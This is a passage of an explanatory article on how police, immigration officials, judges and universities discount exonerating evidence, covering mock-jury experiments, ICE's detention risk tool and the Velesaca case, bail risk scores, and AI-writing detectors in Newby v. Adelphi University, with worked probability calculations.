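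Trainees who received contrary evidence also gave lower ratings to that type of evidence in general. This reaction is harder to defend, because one inconvenient witness in one file is very weak evidence about witnesses as a whole.

Doubting the witness also doesn't justify giving the statement less weight in judging the suspect. Before the witness speaks, an innocent suspect has a 75 percent chance of being cleared and a guilty one has a 25 percent chance. A statement that clears the suspect therefore divides the odds of guilt by 3, and one that incriminates the suspect multiplies them by 3, however suspicious the investigator was beforehand.

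The clearing statement should lower the probability of guilt from 80 to 57 percent. An investigator who first lowers their estimate of the witness's reliability to 29 percent, and then uses that figure to weigh the statement, will mistakenly arrive at 69 percent because they have counted the same suspicion twice.

To detect bias, researchers need to measure people's belief in guilt before and after they see the evidence, not just their trust in its source. People who know a detector's error rates are biased if a failed test raises their belief in guilt more than those rates justify, or a passed test lowers it less. The error rates already account for any reasonable distrust of the detector.

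Researchers can also change the order of the evidence. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly should reach the same conclusion in any order, provided the items and what they reveal about each other stay the same. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) reviews experiments in which an initial belief in guilt affected how students and police officers judged an item such as an alibi, and that judgment then affected how they judged the next item. In other experiments, people who knew about incriminating DNA thought a later eyewitness identification was stronger. Psychologists call this the bias snowball effect. It is reasonable to trust a witness more when DNA evidence supports their identification, but adding the strengthened identification to the DNA as if the two were independent counts the DNA twice.

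### Searches that find nothing

People may also overlook exonerating evidence because it is the absence of something. Psychologists call this tendency the feature-positive effect. They first noticed it in pigeons, which learn more quickly that a light means food than that its absence does. Unlike bias against a suspect, this tendency should also lead people to overlook absences that point to guilt.

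In *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence*, Eerland and Rassin (2012) tried to separate the effect of whether evidence counts for or against a suspect from the effect of whether police find it. They gave 188 Dutch law students a file of about 22 pages on a fistfight. A control group read only the file. The others also read that police had looked for more evidence against the suspect, such as his fingerprints on the victim's clothes, or for evidence in his favour, such as a witness's ulterior motive. In each case, some students read that police had found the evidence and others read that they had not.

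| What the students read | Students | Average estimate of guilt | Would convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 36 | 68% | 58% |
| Police found incriminating evidence | 41 | 84% | 83% |
| Police looked for it and failed | 38 | 67% | 42% |
| Police found exonerating evidence | 38 | 63% | 32% |
| Police looked for it and failed | 35 | 71% | 46% |

Incriminating evidence raised the average estimate of guilt by 15 points, while exonerating evidence lowered it by 5. A failed search for incriminating evidence lowered it by less than 2 points. However, the overall difference between finding and not finding something was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

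The verdicts alone would have shown no discount for exonerating evidence, since incriminating evidence raised the conviction rate by 25 percentage points and exonerating evidence lowered it by 27. The students also did not apply a strict standard of proof, since 60 percent of those who would convict put the probability of guilt at 80 percent or less.

A failed search can also deserve little weight. Fabric rarely holds usable fingerprints, so police could easily find none on the victim's clothes even if the suspect was the attacker. Eerland and Rassin had checked in a pilot study that the incriminating and exonerating findings seemed equally strong, but the file did not give the rate at which each search would succeed if there was something to find.

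In 2017 William Thompson and his colleagues reported two mock-trial experiments in *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*. The defendant had allegedly fired a gun, but investigators found no gunshot residue on him. In the second, the researchers told 420 people called for jury service that a test would detect residue on someone who had fired a gun 0, 50, 60, 90 or 100 percent of the time.

If someone who has not fired a gun never carries residue, the correct weight of a negative test follows from the detection rate. At a 60 percent detection rate, 40 percent of shooters test negative, so a negative test divides the odds of guilt by 2.5. At a 90 percent rate, it divides them by 10. If other evidence made guilt 90 percent probable, a negative test would lower that to 78 percent at the 60 percent detection rate and to 47 percent at the 90 percent rate.

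The jurors were more likely to convict when the detection rate was 0 or 50 percent than when it was 100 percent. But verdicts did not differ among the three middle groups, even though a negative test was four times stronger evidence at 90 percent than at 60. Thompson and his colleagues suggest that jurors give a negative test no weight if it could never detect residue, a great deal if it always would, and moderate weight otherwise.

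Jurors who reason this way will give too little weight to a pass on a good test and too much to a pass on a poor one. This is a crude way to use evidence, but it isn't systematically biased against defendants. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" may be partly to blame. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, a commentary for forensic scientists, calls it potentially misleading. Failing to find a trace is evidence of its absence whenever the search would probably have found it had it been there.

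### Explaining a result away

Prosecutors and experts can give people a reason to disregard an exonerating result. In 2016 the psychologists Sara Appleby and Saul Kassin published experiments on cases like Rivera's, in which a defendant has confessed but DNA excludes him. Mock jurors generally trusted the DNA more than the confession, but they became more willing to convict when the prosecutor offered a theory to explain the mismatch.

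A prosecutor's explanation for a mismatch can legitimately change how much weight a juror gives it. A juror who assumes that a rapist's semen would be found in 99 percent of cases may learn from the prosecutor that 90 percent is more realistic. The mismatch should then divide the odds of guilt by about 10 instead of 100. But a juror who ignores the mismatch merely because the explanation is possible mistakenly drops the factor of 10 as well. To distinguish these responses, researchers would have to tell jurors how often the explanation is true and check whether they used that figure.

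An earlier experiment came closer to showing an unjustified reaction. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) describes a 2007 study by Jenkins and Schuller in which mock jurors read about a woman who accused a man of drugging and sexually assaulting her. Jurors who learned that tests had found no drugs in her blood or urine thought the man less likely to be guilty. This effect disappeared when jurors also heard an expert explain that a negative test does not completely rule out drugging.

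In one of her two accounts of the study, Eerland adds that jurors who heard the expert gave even higher guilt estimates than jurors who heard about no test at all. That would be hard to justify, because a negative result from a test that detects drugs only occasionally should have little effect and should not count against the defendant. Unless the expert also told the jurors something incriminating, they treated an explanation of why the test might be wrong as evidence of guilt.

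Explanations do not always have this effect. In Thompson's first experiment, with 115 students on mock juries, expert testimony about how to interpret the missing residue made no measurable difference, whether it stressed the negative test's value or its limits.

### Witnesses who do not pick the suspect

In a police line-up, a witness looks for the culprit among the suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Picking the suspect incriminates that person, while picking a filler or nobody is a non-identification, which police and courts have often treated as uninformative. Eerland cites Brandon and Davies, who observed in 1973 that witnesses who picked the suspect testified in court, while those who picked nobody or the wrong man were not called.

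In 1980 the psychologists Gary Wells and Rod Lindsay argued that it makes no sense to discount a witness's failure to identify the suspect. They illustrated this with data from an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, in which 84 percent of witnesses picked the suspect when he was guilty and 60 percent did so when he was innocent. An identification therefore multiplied the odds of guilt by only 1.4. Since 16 percent failed to pick a guilty suspect and 40 percent failed to pick an innocent one, a non-identification divided the odds by 2.5.

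These figures come from an unusually misleading line-up. The innocent suspect was someone the witnesses had already seen in another role, which explains why so many picked him. A fair line-up should produce far fewer false identifications, and an identification of the suspect will then usually be stronger evidence than a non-identification. A 2008 analysis of 94 comparisons by Clark, Howell and Davey found this, but also found that non-identifications were evidence of innocence. Witnesses who said they did not know provided no useful evidence either way.

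Wells and Elizabeth Olson returned to the subject in 2002 to study information gain, the amount by which a witness's response changes the probability of guilt. The gain depends on what the police already believe. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70 percent of the time and an innocent one 10 percent of the time. If the suspect is 50 percent likely to be guilty, an identification raises that probability by 37.5 percentage points and a non-identification lowers it by 25. If the suspect is already 90 percent likely to be guilty, an identification raises it by only 8 points, while a non-identification lowers it by 15.

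Police who are almost certain that a suspect is guilty should therefore learn more from a witness who fails to pick him than from one who picks him. They may be tempted instead to discount the failure by blaming the witness's memory. Fear or poor memory can explain a non-identification, but poor memory can also lead a witness to pick the wrong person.

Repeated line-ups make the problem worse. The memory researcher John Wixted argues that the first identification test is the most informative and should be the main evidence in court, according to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*. His view of eyewitness reliability remains disputed. But if police show a witness the same suspect until the witness picks him, a court that hears only about the last line-up doesn't learn that the witness failed to pick him in the earlier ones. An agency that reported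 only the last of several polygraphs would leave out exonerating results in the same way.

### Attempts to correct the discount

In one experiment, instructions to think more critically did not make officers more accurate about an innocent suspect. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers a file based on a real Dutch miscarriage of justice. After an attack on two children in a park in Schiedam in 2000, a court convicted Kees B., who had confessed and then retracted his confession. Years later another man confessed, and DNA evidence confirmed his guilt.

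The officers first read a file of evidence against Kees B., which placed the attack between 17:15 and 17:34. They then learned that he could not have reached the park before 17:27, which left him at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, attack them and flee. Some officers had to reconstruct what had happened instead of naming a suspect, and some had to list how the new evidence contradicted their first analysis.

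Average guilt ratings were between 42 and 45 out of 100 in all four groups, and the statistical analysis supported the conclusion that the instructions had no effect on these ratings. The instructions did change what the officers wanted to do next. For example, those who had looked for contradictions proposed more investigative steps that could prove them wrong.

The ratings do not show how much the officers discounted the new timeline, because no group of officers rated Kees B.'s guilt without the exonerating evidence. In a pilot study, 36 people recruited online gave him an average guilt rating of 51 before seeing the timeline, but they were a different kind of sample. Kees B. could also still have been guilty given the timeline, so the correct rating on the evidence in the file was not necessarily zero.

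Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mixed results. Lenz and her colleagues cite a study by O'Brien in which people became less biased when they had to argue against their own hypothesis. Rassin found that considering alternative scenarios helped, but a later study by Niccolson and Rassin did not replicate this. In some of the studies that found no benefit, the researchers had failed to create any bias to correct.

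### Blame and undiscovered errors

Most participants in these experiments were students or trainees who read a short file and made a judgment in one sitting. These conditions are not equivalent to police work, as Ask himself stresses. Real investigators know more, work in teams and have months to reconsider, but they also have bosses, deadlines and reputations.

A few studies include part of this setting. Rebelius describes an experiment in which 104 experienced investigators read about professional norms that stressed either efficiency or thoroughness. Those who read about efficiency went through a case faster and less deeply, and were less open to a witness statement that arrived late. In the Schiedam experiment, officers who had worked for the criminal investigation office rated the innocent suspect's guilt about 9 points higher than other officers did. Officers were not assigned to that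 office at random, so we don't know whether the work made them more suspicious or the office attracted people who were already suspicious.

Exonerating evidence can also be lost before anyone weighs it. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes a field experiment in which people who had given someone an alibi came back several days later. The researchers told some of them that a witness had identified the person, or that a camera had recorded the person in the room where a theft took place. The paper reports that this undermined the alibis. A jury in such a case might correctly weigh everything it heard but never hear from the alibi witness.

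None of these experiments reproduces the blame an official faces for a mistake. Suppose an official would be blamed equally for clearing a guilty person and for acting against an innocent one, but only if the mistake came to light. If half of the wrongly cleared people are eventually discovered but only 1 in 20 of the wrongly accused, the official minimises expected blame by acting against anyone more than 9 percent likely to be guilty. A suspect who starts with a 50 percent probability of guilt and passes the sensitive polygraph from the spy example falls to 19 percent, which is still above that threshold, so the official may understand the result perfectly and still ignore it.

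Officials can also misjudge a detector when its errors stay hidden. In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 criminal suspects, 1,000 guilty people passed and 800 innocent people failed. If half of the false passes and 5 percent of the false fails were discovered, officials would hear about 500 false passes and only 40 false fails. They would conclude from experience that passes were far less trustworthy than fails, although about the same share of each was wrong.

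In other institutions, false passes are the errors that go undiscovered. Police who drop suspects after a passed polygraph, as Orne described, may come to trust passes too much. To predict which way an institution will err, we would need to know which of its mistakes anyone follows up. The same problem arises each time a judge overrules a risk score to release someone.

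## Risk scores that recommend release: the US immigration detention tool and bail courts

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a hearing or commit a crime, so a low score is evidence in favor of release. In January 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help officers decide whom to detain. At first the tool could recommend release. Officers often rejected that recommendation, and in June 2017 ICE removed the option from the tool.

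### From answers to a recommendation

US law requires ICE to detain some immigrants, such as people with certain criminal convictions. ICE can choose to detain many others, release them, or release them on bond, a deposit of at least $1,500. To qualify for release, a person must convince an ICE officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the tool works. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy. If the law requires detention, the tool then recommends it regardless of risk. Otherwise, the recommendation depends on two scores. The danger score is based on the number, severity and recency of the person's crimes. The flight score was originally based on facts such as length of residence, family ties, a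 stable address and whether the person had a lawyer.

The tool rates the danger and flight scores as low, medium or high, and the two ratings together determine the recommendation. In 2013 it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. People with low ratings for both danger and flight could get a release recommendation. The officer then agreed with the recommendation or explained why not, and a supervisor made the final decision.

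This design allows ICE to change someone's recommendation without learning anything new about them, by changing the points for each fact, the severity of each crime, the thresholds between ratings, or the recommendation for each pair of ratings. Evans and Koulish (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020), who obtained the scoring rules through a freedom of information lawsuit, found that ICE had moved some characteristics from low to moderate danger. They also found that ICE made changes of this kind to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool.

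### Four recommendations become two

In February 2015 the Obama administration rewrote the scoring to match its new enforcement priorities. According to Koulish and Evans, people who had entered the country unlawfully after January 1, 2014 could no longer get a low flight-risk rating, and drug possession now led to a medium danger rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond. The Trump administration removed the release recommendation two years later.

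In the New York field office's records, the tool last recommended bond on February 13, 2015, and last recommended release on June 5, 2017, according to Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*. After release recommendations ended, ICE said the tool could still give advice on bond, VICE reported, but Hausman found no bond recommendations in the 11,185 New York cases after February 13, 2015.

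His figures for people with low ratings for both danger and flight show how the tool's advice and ICE's decisions changed:

| Year | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE released | ICE set bond | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 66 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 116 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 94 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 66 |
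| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 3 | 208 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 158 |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 |

ICE was already rejecting many of the tool's release recommendations before it removed them from the tool. In 2016 the tool recommended release for 82 low-risk people and ICE released 47, so it rejected at least 43 percent of those recommendations. In 2017 it rejected at least 78 percent.

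After June 2017, the tool still rated people as low risk, but it now recommended "supervisor to determine" for most of them. In 2018 it did so for 144 of the 163 low-risk people in New York. The favourable finding remained in the file but was left out of the conclusion, much as when a firearms laboratory requires examiners to report clear disagreement between two bullets as "inconclusive".

### Adjusting the tool to fit the overrides

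According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool partly by how often supervisors overrode it. That is a poor test of a detector, because a tool can agree with officials more often by copying their mistakes. It also meant that each time a supervisor overrode a recommendation to release someone, ICE had a reason to make the tool recommend release less often.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. Their rate of objection changed even when the tool did not, and roughly tripled, from about 4 to almost 14 percent, as the 2016 presidential election approached. The mix of cases may also have changed, but Koulish and Calvo attribute part of the pattern to politics and officers' preference for tougher outcomes.

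In New York, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people with a low danger rating in February 2017 and almost 40 percent in May. The rate dropped in June because the new version stopped recommending release, leaving supervisors no release recommendations to override, not because they had changed their minds about low-risk people.

If the tool's recommendations carried any information about risk, a recommendation to release should have been the hardest to dismiss, because it was rare. Defense One (2018) reports that the tool recommended release in 0.6 percent of cases between July 2012 and December 2013. In New York the share was about 5 percent before June 2017, or roughly 7.5 percent excluding the third or so of cases in which the law required detention. At 7.5 percent, the law of total probability implies that a release recommendation should have lowered the estimated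 risk about 12 times as far, on average, as the other recommendations raised it.

### How much the release recommendation had counted

The strongest evidence on the effect of the 2017 change comes from Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), which compares decisions just before and just after June 5, 2017. The share of people who got release or bond fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. A gradual change in the people ICE arrested, or in officers' attitudes, should not produce a sudden drop on that date.

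After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers were only slightly more likely to disagree with it. When they did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman notes that ICE changed the flight scores at the same time, so he could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation.

His results also suggest that release recommendations had been helping some people get out, even though officers rejected them well over half the time. Releases dropped suddenly after the recommendation was removed. If officers had been ignoring it, removing it would have made no difference.

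### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020, civil rights lawyers sued ICE in federal court in New York on behalf of detained immigrants. They alleged that since mid-2017 ICE's New York office had followed an unannounced policy of detaining virtually everyone it arrested, including people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. According to the complaint, ICE released nearly half of low-risk people, with or without bond, in 2013 and 2014, but only about 2 percent after mid-2017.

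Hausman did his analysis for the plaintiffs and had worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, but he used ICE's own records. He found that 47 percent of low-risk people got release or bond between January 2013 and June 5, 2017, compared with almost 4 percent afterwards.

ICE denied having such a policy. A senior official in its New York office said that officers considered each case individually, that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more released immigrants nationwide were missing their hearings.

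Judge Hellerstein was not persuaded in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, as the case was then called. ICE had not shown that these numbers changed sharply around 2017, and other evidence indicated that it was arresting more people without criminal records. He wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". This was a preliminary finding, made before any trial, that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed.

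The timing is less clear than the complaint suggests. Of everyone it assessed, the New York office detained 60 percent without bond in 2014, 92 percent in 2015 and 99 percent in 2018. Most of the decline in releases therefore came with the Obama administration's changes, two years before the alleged policy began. Hellerstein thought he did not need the exact date to see that ICE's practice had changed.

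On March 31, 2020, Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. By that date the office was already detaining more than nine in ten people without bond, so the cutoff gave detainees a less generous standard than the office had applied in 2013 or 2014.

ICE appealed but later withdrew the appeal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Velesaca v. Decker*). The parties settled in March 2022. ICE admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to decide each case individually and not to adopt a blanket policy against release (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement*, 2022).

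The settlement required ICE to tell New York officers that the tool could only recommend detention or refer the decision to a supervisor, and that officers could still choose release or bond. It did not require ICE to restore the release recommendation. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025, 0.8 percent of cases ended in release and 0.4 percent in bond. According to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the organisations that brought the case, the court ordered ICE to develop a compliance plan and extended the monitoring.

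These numbers show that reminding officers of their discretion was not enough. A release recommendation might not have been enough either, since the New York office had rejected most of those it received in early 2017.

### The tool since the settlement

ICE kept using the tool, but inconsistently. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3 percent, according to an inspector general's audit reported in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and judged the written justification insufficient in 190. ICE never ran the assessment for 43 percent of the people it detained in 2022 and 33 percent in 2023, according to an article in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *AILA Law Journal* (2026).

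If the tool still had only the two outputs that the settlement describes, ICE could detain anyone without contradicting the tool. Officers would have had to explain a deviation only when they released someone, so an audit of deviations would find poorly explained releases but miss poorly explained detentions.

The AILA Law Journal also describes a separate ICE program, the Hurricane Score, which rates immigrants from one to five on how likely they are to abscond. Officers use it to help decide how closely to supervise people outside detention. The audit and the settlement do not show whether ICE has since restored a release option to the older tool.

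### Kentucky judges and lenient defaults

In criminal courts, by comparison, risk tools can still recommend the lenient option, and judges can reject it. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The default for people with low or moderate risk was release without a money payment, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges in counties with a larger white population followed the lenient default more often than judges in counties with a larger Black population. The same judges were also more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed bail practice at first, but the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

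A judge might override a score because they know something about the defendant that it leaves out. That could explain individual overrides, but it couldn't easily explain a racial gap in overrides among otherwise similar defendants unless the missing information also differed by race. To justify discounting a low score more for one group, a judge would need evidence that the score was less reliable for that group, not just the tool's overall error rate.

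In later research, Albright found that lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases. She suggested that the recommendation protected them from blame if a released person later committed a crime. This may also help explain the results at ICE, where officers can share the blame for a mistaken release only if the tool recommended it.

### Virginia and the Public Safety Assessment

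Virginia uses a risk score in sentencing to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could receive an alternative to jail or prison. Citing Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of the score, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Hausman reports that judges overrode 57 percent of the recommendations for an alternative and 27 percent of those against one.

The same figures show that 43 percent of people with a favourable recommendation got an alternative to prison, compared with 27 percent of people with an unfavourable one. The recommendation may therefore have influenced judges even though they often overrode it. A high override rate can also arise because judges start out much more inclined to choose prison than the tool's designers were.

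Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges consider them less blameworthy. Sentencing has goals besides preventing crime, so a judge who overrides the tool's recommendation for this reason may still fully accept its prediction.

Override rates also don't show how much the score influences judges. A judge who never saw the score might still release most low-risk people, because the judge and the tool both consider the defendant's criminal record. To measure the score's influence, researchers need to show it to judges in some cases and withhold it in others.

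In about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that predicts missed hearings and new crimes from a person's age, current charge and record. Kosuke Imai and his colleagues found that seeing the assessment changed the judge's decisions little on average.

In a later analysis of the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and his colleagues found that the tool was harsher than the judge. When the judge saw the assessment, he or she rejected only about a tenth of the recommendations to release someone without cash bail, but almost half of those to require it. Following the tool in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Hausman cites similar figures from another criminal bail study.

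| Setting | Officials rejected the favourable recommendation | Officials rejected the unfavourable recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Virginia sentencing | 57% | 27% |
| Dane County bail | About a tenth | Almost half |
| Criminal bail study cited by Hausman | 12% | Over half |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the favourable option and the people who come before the officials differ between these settings. But they show that officials do not always discount a favourable score, and that some judges discount an unfavourable one more. Hausman knew of no other setting in which officials almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, and he suggests that ICE officers may be less independent than judges.

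### Can ICE's overrides be justified?

ICE officers interview people and may learn things the tool does not record, which is a good reason to allow overrides. But this information should sometimes help the detained person too. For example, an officer might learn that someone rated high risk has a sick child and has attended every previous hearing. If officers were mainly correcting the tool's omissions, we would expect them to have overridden some recommendations to detain, at least where the law did not require detention.

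Private information also can't easily explain why supervisors' overrides in New York more than doubled between February and May 2017. The government had issued new instructions in February to enforce immigration law regardless of a person's criminal history or risk. ICE defended its detentions by citing arrests and convictions, but the danger score already included some of these facts, so ICE risked counting them twice.

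The complaint in Velesaca alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people whose bond hearings went ahead, which is another sign that ICE was detaining people unnecessarily. Those judges had more time and could hear from a lawyer, so their decisions do not prove that the officers were unreasonable on the day of arrest.

Officers may also be cautious because a mistaken release is more visible than a mistaken detention, but that doesn't make a low score less accurate. The law allows some caution by requiring the immigrant to satisfy the officer that release is safe. An officer can apply that standard and still take a low score into account.

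Detention policy is partly a political choice, and the tool was never politically neutral. Koulish and Calvo say the Obama administration was trying to nudge officers towards less punitive decisions with it. A later administration could reasonably want a stricter threshold. In Velesaca, however, the government argued that it had no blanket policy of detention, not that the law allowed one. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes openly, even when they carry them out through software.

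### Why removing a recommendation differs from discounting it

An officer who distrusts the tool can give a release recommendation little weight and still let it tip a close case. When ICE removes the recommendation, the low-risk person instead receives one that also goes to people with higher risk. A made-up example shows what the officer loses:

| Recommendation | People who would attend their hearings | People who would flee | Effect on the odds of flight |
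|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 30% | 5% | Divides by 6 |
| Supervisor decides | 40% | 40% | None |
| Detain | 30% | 55% | Multiplies by 1.8 |

Suppose ICE sends everyone in the first row to a supervisor. Referral to a supervisor then goes to 70 percent of the people who would attend and 45 percent of those who would flee, so it divides the odds of flight by about 1.6. The low-risk person loses most of the benefit of a favourable assessment. If ICE instead recommends detaining everyone in the first row, "detain" goes to 60 percent of each group and no longer helps predict who would flee.

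A detention recommendation that almost everyone receives is weak evidence that a person will flee. If a tool recommends detaining 90 percent of the people who would attend their hearings, its recommendation can multiply the odds of flight by at most about 1.1, even if it also recommends detaining everyone who would flee. Officers who kept following ICE's detention recommendations at nearly the old rate were therefore probably giving them too much weight.

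Removing the recommendation also hides supervisors' disagreement with it. Before June 2017, a supervisor who detained someone against the tool's recommendation recorded the override and a reason for it. Afterwards, the same decision no longer counted as an override. Hausman could still identify low-risk detainees in New York because ICE had kept their danger and flight ratings. If ICE had deleted those too, the plaintiffs in Velesaca would have found it much harder to show that ICE was detaining people its own tool rated low risk.

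## AI-writing detectors in universities: Newby v. Adelphi University

In the ICE cases, one tool produced both the favourable and the unfavourable results, but in university discipline they often come from different detectors, because a student flagged by one can run the essay through others. Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York in November 2024, when Turnitin, software that checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing, scored one of his essays as 100 percent AI-generated. His parents ran it through two other detectors, and both gave it 0 percent, but the university upheld the accusation.

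### What an AI-writing detector measures

An AI-writing detector estimates how closely a text resembles the output of language models. These models tend to choose predictable words and write sentences of similar length, while human writing varies more, according to Cheng, Lin and colleagues' *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025). The simplest detectors use a language model to calculate how probable a text's words are. Commercial ones such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text to distinguish between the two, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Turnitin and Grammarly report the percentage of the text that looks AI-generated, not the probability that a student cheated.

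### The accusation and the appeal

Newby, who is autistic, wrote the essay with help from a tutor in Adelphi's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative AI features. Oelze reported that Newby said yes. According to Newsday, Newby maintained that he had told Oelze his help with grammar came from a tutor.

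According to the judgment, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze reported Newby to the university on November 20, citing the Turnitin score. Newby denied using AI and submitted the two contrary results, from Grammarly's AI detector and ZeroGPT. Michael LaCombe, the academic integrity officer, told him on December 3 that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed on December 5, and LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty thought Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

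Adelphi had evidence besides Turnitin's score. Oelze wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student", and Adelphi pointed to his ten years of grading. His judgment deserves some weight, although people are poor at this task. When Cheng and colleagues asked five researchers to sort texts into five levels of AI use, the researchers were right 19 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be. A professor who knows a student's earlier work may do better.

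### What the judge decided

Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on January 28, 2026, and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. New York courts can overturn a private university's disciplinary decision if it has no rational basis or if the university did not substantially follow its own rules.

Marber relied first on an email that Oelze sent Newby the day after LaCombe's decision. Oelze wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and he encouraged Newby to object again, which Marber thought undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser of his choice that its code of conduct promised, and had let LaCombe decide the appeal against his own decision. Finally, the code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on the preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that misconduct was more likely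 than not. LaCombe had "failed to even consider" the results from the other two detectors.

Marber did not decide whether any of the three detectors was accurate, how much a "human-written" result should count, or whether Newby had used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not, but the judgment contains no such finding. Adelphi could have met her objection on this ground by weighing the two "human-written" results and explaining why it still believed the professor. Marber was also a trial judge applying one university's code, so her decision does not bind other courts.

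Adelphi told Newsday that it was evaluating the decision. No news report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

### How much a "human-written" result is worth

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three detectors on 72 journal abstracts from before ChatGPT and 144 that AI models had written from the same titles. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and on others that AI had rewritten. The table below gives the odds that AI wrote or rewrote a text, using Pratama's rates in the first three rows and rates from the Pangram test in the last two.

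| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts passed | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0% | 2.8% | No estimate | 36 |
| ZeroGPT | 16.7% | 45.1% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| DetectGPT | 31.9% | 52.1% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Pangram, social sciences | 0.02% | 26.5% | About 3,700 | 3.8 |
| Pangram, health sciences | 0.02% | 45.2% | About 2,700 | 2.2 |

Pangram's figures show that its flags are far stronger evidence than its passes, though the exact strength of a flag is uncertain because Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract. A university that used Pangram could reasonably act on a flag and still give a pass only modest weight. Flags and passes from ZeroGPT are both weak evidence.

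Newby's case depends on how such a weak pass combines with a Turnitin flag. At launch, Turnitin claimed to catch 97 percent of AI writing and wrongly flag 1 percent of human writing, but it later acknowledged that the second figure could be up to four times higher in some cases, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. Suppose that AI wrote 10 percent of the essays in a course, that Grammarly's detector has the same error rates as ZeroGPT, and that all three detectors err independently. The probability that AI wrote a flagged essay is then:

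| Turnitin's false positive rate | After the flag | After one contrary pass | After two contrary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 76% |
| 4% | 73% | 59% | 44% |

At the lower false positive rate, a university could weigh both passes and still find against the student. At the higher rate, the passes bring the probability below one half, which would decide the case in the student's favor if there were no other evidence. An official cannot tell which situation applies without looking at the passes.

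The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* makes the common mistake of taking a 1 percent false positive rate to mean that about 1 in 100 flags is wrong. In the first row, between 8 and 9 in 100 flags are wrong, because human essays greatly outnumber AI ones.

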